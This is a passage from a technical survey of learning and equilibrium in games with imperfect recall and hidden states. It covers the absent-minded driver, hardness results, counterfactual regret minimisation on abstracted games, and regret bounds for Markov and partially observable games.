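$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2.$$

The best choice is $p=2/3$, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. The only two complete plans, "always exit" and "always continue", give 0 and 1, so drawing one of them at random before setting off can't give an expected payoff above 1.

Under Kuhn's theorem, mixed strategies and infoset-based policies are equivalent when players have perfect recall. Here, each can produce outcome distributions that the other cannot. With $p=2/3$, the driver takes the second exit in 2/9 of his trips, but no mixture of the two plans ever takes it. A driver who tosses a coin to choose between the plans passes both exits half the time and never takes the second. No policy can match this, because passing both exits half the time requires $p^2=1/2$, and the driver then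 takes the second exit in about 21% of trips.

The payoff is quadratic in $p$, so no loss vector can represent it. Averaging policies also no longer averages their payoffs. The policies $p=0$ and $p=1$ earn 1/2 on average, while their average, $p=1/2$, earns 1.25.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with three decisions, where the driver earns 6 only by continuing twice and then leaving. Always continuing or always leaving earns 0, while continuing with probability 2/3 at each decision earns 8/9 on average. A driver with perfect recall would earn 6. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) shows that this gain from remembering can be unbounded. For example, if only the last of 100 identical exits gives a reward, the forgetful driver takes it on less than 0.4% of trips under any policy.

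### Forgetting one's own action

The driver forgets whether he has already made a decision. Tewolde and colleagues also describe a penalty shoot-out, adapted from a game by Wichardt, in which the shooter always knows which decision she is making but forgets her first choice before she makes the second. She chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking. She can score only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way.

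Suppose a goal pays 1 and anything else pays 0. If the shooter chooses left with probability $u$ the first time and $w$ the second, and the goalkeeper dives left with probability $g$, the expected payoff is

$$uw(1-g)+(1-u)(1-w)g.$$

The second infoset contains states with different histories of the shooter's own actions. Her probability of reaching a state now depends on the state as well as the infoset, so the product $uw$ remains.

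If both players choose left and right with equal probability, the shooter's choices match half the time and she scores in a quarter of episodes. Always choosing left would raise this to a half, but then the goalkeeper would always dive left. The shooter can guarantee a scoring rate of only 1/4, but her best response to any goalkeeper policy scores at least 1/2 of the time. Every pair of policies therefore has an exploitability gap of at least 1/4, so none is an equilibrium.

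Low regret is also impossible. An adversary who knows the shooter's policy can hold her expected payoff to at most 1/4 in every episode by diving to the side where she is more likely to complete a shot. As in matching pennies, always choosing one of the two sides would have earned at least $T/2$, so every learner has regret of at least $T/4$.

If the shooter could toss a coin before each episode and remember the result until the kick, she could guarantee 1/2. Tewolde and colleagues exclude such strategies because they would give her memory that she is not supposed to have in this game.

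### How hard forgetful games are to solve

Forgetting makes some games hard even without an opponent. One such game uses a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, such as "$v_1$ is true or $v_2$ is false or $v_5$ is true". Chance picks one condition and asks the player for the values of its variables one at a time. The player sees only the current variable and forgets the earlier questions and answers. It wins if its answers satisfy the condition. It can always win only if some assignment satisfies every condition at once, so finding a policy that always wins means solving the puzzle.

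Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that deciding whether a forgetful player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-complete, so a fast general method would also solve many other problems that researchers believe are intractable. According to *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), they also proved that finding the best guaranteed payoff without randomising is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class that researchers believe is even harder. With perfect recall, by contrast, the sequence form gives a linear program that is only as large as the game tree.

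Tewolde and colleagues show that every game with imperfect recall has polynomial expected payoffs, and they give an efficient way to turn any given polynomials into a game with those payoffs. Deciding whether such a game has an approximate Nash equilibrium, to high precision, is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, even in two-player zero-sum games where one player has perfect recall.

They also study weaker solutions that treat each infoset as a separate player. In one, no infoset can gain by changing its action probabilities while the others keep theirs. The even policy in the shoot-out meets this condition against an even goalkeeper, because changing only one of the two choices leaves the score at 1/4, even though changing both would double it. For one player, such solutions are easier to approximate than an optimal policy, at least at moderate precision.

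Some kinds of forgetting are less harmful. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) defines A-loss recall, in which a player who is not absent-minded confuses two histories only if they first differ in one of her own actions. The shooter has this kind of recall. It doesn't reduce the best payoff a player can get against a fixed opponent, because some deterministic plan is optimal and a player who knows her plan can work out which actions she took. The shoot-out is difficult only because the shooter also has to be unpredictable. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) describes games with A-loss recall as the largest class previously known to have polynomial-time solutions, and finds a larger class by converting other games into this form.

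### When counterfactual regret minimisation still works

Simplifying a game so that the players forget unimportant details saves computer memory. Tewolde and colleagues note that the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em relied on such games. Researchers ran counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which places a separate learner at each infoset, on these games before anyone had proved a guarantee for it there.

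*No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues, 2012) gave the first regret bound for counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) in a general class of games with imperfect recall. Its running example is die-roll poker, where each player privately rolls a die before each of two betting rounds and the higher sum wins. In the imperfect-recall version, players in the second round remember the betting and the sum of their dice but not the separate rolls, so they can't distinguish a 1 then a 5 from a 4 then a 2. This reduces the number of infoset-action pairs from 2,610 to 860.

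This is harmless because the merged situations are equivalent. Lanctot and colleagues call a game well-formed if any two merged infosets have matching endings that meet four conditions:

- The payoffs are proportional.
- The chance probabilities are proportional.
- The opponent can't distinguish the matching histories at any point.
- The player's own later infosets and actions are the same.

The regrets at the merged infosets are then proportional to one another, so a learner that keeps their sum small also keeps each of them small. The average regret of CFR, measured in the original game with full memory, is at most

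$$\frac{\Delta K\sqrt A}{\sqrt T},$$

where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs. In die-roll poker, $K$ is the number of merged infosets. If the payoffs are only approximately proportional, the bound gains a constant that doesn't shrink as $T$ grows.

Their experiments also included games that the theory doesn't cover. In phantom tic-tac-toe, where players can't see each other's moves, letting players forget the order of their successful moves cut memory use by 87% with a small increase in regret. In the dice game Bluff, remembering only the last eight bids cut memory use by 85%, again with little extra regret after millions of iterations. These versions of the games are not well-formed because players forget details that the opponent could have used to distinguish the histories.

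Breaking that condition can also make CFR fail completely. In another of their examples, chance draws one of four deals, and player 1 learns only which pair the deal belongs to. Player 1 can then end the game for a payoff of 0 or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 sees the deal and can either end the game or let player 1 choose between l and r, but by then player 1 has forgotten the pair.

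CFR settles on a policy where player 1 always stops and would choose l or r with equal probability. No local learner can improve by changing its own choice, because going on is bad if the later choice is random, and neither l nor r is better as long as both pairs count equally. But player 1 would earn $(1-\xi)/4$ per game by going on with just one of the pairs and then choosing r, where $\xi$, between 0 and 1, is the amount player 1 loses when player 2 ends the game on an unfavourable deal. With $\xi=0.2$, the average regret stays at 0.2 forever, even though CFR computes every loss exactly.

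### The price of remembering everything

The alternative is to remember every observation and action. In a game with 5 possible observations, 3 actions and 10 steps, the last layer alone can have

$$5\times(5\times3)^9\approx192\text{ billion}$$

infosets. The whole tree has about 618 billion actions. Even the best rate for such a tree, $\sqrt{A_{\mathcal X}T}$ without constants or logarithms, stays above the maximum possible regret of $HT$ for about six billion episodes. A bound that is polynomial in $X$ can therefore be exponential in $H$.

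A game with very few states can have a very large tree. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) constructs a game with two hidden states, two actions and two observations whose tree form needs at least $4^{H-1}$ infosets, where $H$ is the number of steps. That is about 262,000 infosets for ten steps and 275 billion for twenty.

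The number of states stays small because many histories lead to the same state. If both players can see the current state, the game is an ordinary Markov game. A Markov policy chooses actions based only on the current state and step. With 5 states per step, 3 actions and 10 steps, it has 150 action probabilities.

A learner loses nothing by ignoring the history if its opponent has a fixed Markov policy. But if the opponent picks one of several policies before each episode, the early moves are clues to which one it picked. A learner with a Markov policy can't use these clues, just as a player who forgets the early moves can't.

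### Competing with the best policy in a Markov game

A small number of states doesn't make low regret possible. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove that if the learner can't see the opponent's actions, its worst-case regret is at least of order

$$\min\{\sqrt{2^HT},\,T\}.$$

This holds with at most two states per step, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent.

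The proof uses a combination lock. A secret code of $H$ binary digits determines the correct action at every state, and the learner gets the high reward only if all its actions are correct. Each step has two possible states, one meaning that every action so far was correct and the other that the learner has already made a mistake. The opponent randomly swaps their roles before every episode, so the next state looks like a coin toss whether or not the learner's action was correct. Only the final reward contains any information about the code, so the learner faces a bandit with $2^H$ arms, or about a billion for $H=30$.

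This agrees with the bounds for tree games, since the lock has more than $2^H$ infosets when written as a tree.

Learning can take exponentially many episodes even if the learner sees the opponent's actions and the opponent never changes its policy. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows this using an opponent with memory that simulates a hidden state. The opponent's action determines what the learner observes next, and the opponent chooses that action with the probability that a hidden-state problem would assign to the observation after the same history. Hidden-state problems can take exponentially many episodes to learn, so this game can too.

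Their positive results need much richer feedback, in which the opponent reveals its entire policy after each episode. A learner that has estimated the transition probabilities can then work out how other policies would have done. These are the main combinations of benchmark and feedback, without logarithms and constants:

| Benchmark | What the learner sees | Opponent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
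| Best fixed policy | Own path | Any | At least $\min\{\sqrt{2^HT},T\}$ |
| Best Markov policy | Opponent's actions too | One fixed policy with memory | At least $\min\{2^H,T\}$ |
| Best Markov policy | Opponent's actions too | Random choice among $H$ Markov policies | At least $\min\{2^H,T\}/H$ |
| Best Markov policy | Opponent's policy after each episode | Any | At most $\sqrt{H^4S^2AT}$ |
| Best policy with memory | Opponent's policy after each episode | Any Markov policies | At least $\min\{2^H,T\}$ |
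| Value of the game | Own path | Any | At most $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AT}$ |

Here $S$ is the number of states. In the upper bound for revealed policies, $A$ is the number of action pairs. If the opponent uses only a limited number of policies and reveals them, the learner can also compete with policies that have memory, though the guarantee weakens as the number of opponent policies grows.

The upper bound for revealed policies does not account for computing time. Liu, Wang and Jin prove that achieving sublinear regret against the best Markov policy is computationally hard even if the learner knows the game and the opponent draws its policies at random from a small known set.

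### Competing with the value of the game

Tian and colleagues achieve a shortfall of order $T^{2/3}$ relative to the value of the game, an easier benchmark, without seeing the opponent's actions. This bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has. Their learner keeps an optimistic value estimate and a small bandit algorithm at every state.

The exponent 2/3 is hard to improve with this design because value estimates lag behind changes in the opponent's play. Suppose an opponent causes no loss at a second-step state for 990,000 episodes and then a loss of 1 in each of the next 10,000. The running average at that state never exceeds 0.01, so the first-step learner receives an estimated loss of at most 100 in total, while the real loss is 10,000. Forgetting old data after $W$ episodes shortens the lag to about $W$, but repeatedly relearning the right actions adds a loss of about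 $T/\sqrt W$. The two are equal at $W=T^{2/3}$.

*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a stronger benchmark, the empirical Nash value. It restricts the opponent at each state to the action probabilities it used there in some episode. Against a fixed opponent, this benchmark is the payoff of the best response, so the shortfall from it is ordinary regret. The paper's bound on the shortfall is of order $\sqrt{LT}$ if the opponent switches policy $L$ times, and never worse than order $T^{2/3}$.

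*Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, November 2026), by the same researchers, achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$ against every opponent. The algorithm keeps a large collection of candidate tables, each predicting the future loss at every state. One set of weights tracks how well each table has predicted across whole episodes. At each state, the learner then mixes the tables' recommended actions using local weights, chosen to limit the difference between the predicted losses and the real loss of the whole episode.

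The bound is $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AT}$, as in the table above, and it also holds for the empirical Nash value. But there can be up to $(HT+1)^S$ candidate tables, which is about $10^{140}$ tables for 20 states, ten steps and a million episodes. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the same rate is an open question.

### Observations that reveal the hidden state

Liu, Szepesvári and Jin study when a learner in a game with hidden states can avoid treating every history separately. Their answer is the weakly revealing condition, which concerns the matrix of probabilities of each joint observation in each hidden state, with one column per state. The condition requires the matrix's $S$-th singular value, where $S$ is the number of states, to be at least some $\alpha>0$. Two different probability distributions over the states then always produce different distributions of observations.

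Suppose there are two states and two observations, and each state produces "its own" observation with probability $q$. The matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}q&1-q\\1-q&q\end{pmatrix},$$

and its smaller singular value is $|2q-1|$. With $q=0.9$ this is 0.8, while with $q=0.5$ it is 0 and the observations are useless. If there are fewer observations than states, a version of the condition uses several consecutive steps instead of one.

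In self-play, their algorithm keeps every model of the game that fits the past data almost as well as the best one. It values each pair of policies optimistically under these models and plays an equilibrium of the resulting game. The number of episodes it needs to find an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is polynomial in $H$, $1/\alpha$ and the numbers of states, actions and observations, and proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors. The bound does not include the number of infosets. But the algorithm pools both players' observations, and its computing time is not polynomial in general.

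Against a live opponent, the learner cannot rely on the pooled observations, because the state may be visible only to the opponent. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin prove that a learner who sees only its own observations can then fall short of the value of the game by an exponential amount, even if $\alpha=1$ and the opponent plays a fixed deterministic policy that the learner knows.

If the players reveal their observations and actions after each episode, as in a game replay, the shortfall from the value drops to order $\sqrt T$ against any opponent. This result needs the single-step condition. Under the multi-step version, low regret is impossible in general, even with replays. Competing with the best fixed policy also remains infeasible, because it is infeasible in ordinary Markov games, which are a special case with $\alpha=1$.

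Arora's policy-regret result for opponents with limited memory assumes that the learner's own observations are revealing, so it doesn't need replays. The learner keeps one policy for a stretch of episodes, but stops early if the data are inconsistent with the model used to choose the policy.

Every tree game with perfect recall satisfies the weakly revealing condition with $\alpha=1$ if each pair of infosets, one per player, counts as a state. This doesn't help for tree games, because the number of such states grows with $XY$, while the tree algorithms depend on $X+Y$.

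### Linear rewards

*Towards Provably Efficient Learning of Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps perfect recall and instead simplifies the rewards by assuming they are linear in a feature vector. The expected reward at a hidden state is then $\phi(s,a,b)^\top\theta$, where $\phi$ lists $d$ known features and $\theta$ is an unknown vector. Ideally, the learner would estimate the $d$ entries of $\theta$ instead of a separate loss for each of its $A_{\mathcal X}$ actions.

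The learner doesn't see the state, so it can't look up $\phi$. Zhao, Chen and colleagues therefore build composite feature vectors for the infosets. The formula for the loss vector suggests a natural form:

$$\bar\phi^t(x,a)=\sum_{s\in x,\,b}p_{1:h}(s)\,\nu^t_{1:h}(y(s),b)\,\phi(s,a,b).$$

The learner's expected reward is then linear in its sequence form, with coefficients $\bar\phi^t(x,a)^\top\theta$. But the composite vectors $\bar\phi^t(x,a)$ depend on the chance probabilities and the opponent's current policy, and a learner with trajectory feedback knows neither.

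Linear rewards can't remove the dependence on $X$ without such extra information. In the earlier lower-bound game with a hidden string of zeros and ones, the reward is linear with a single feature, the digit that belongs to the action. The regret is still of order $\sqrt{HA_{\mathcal X}T}$, even if the learner knows $\theta=1$ and the opponent is passive, because the learner doesn't know how likely each string is.
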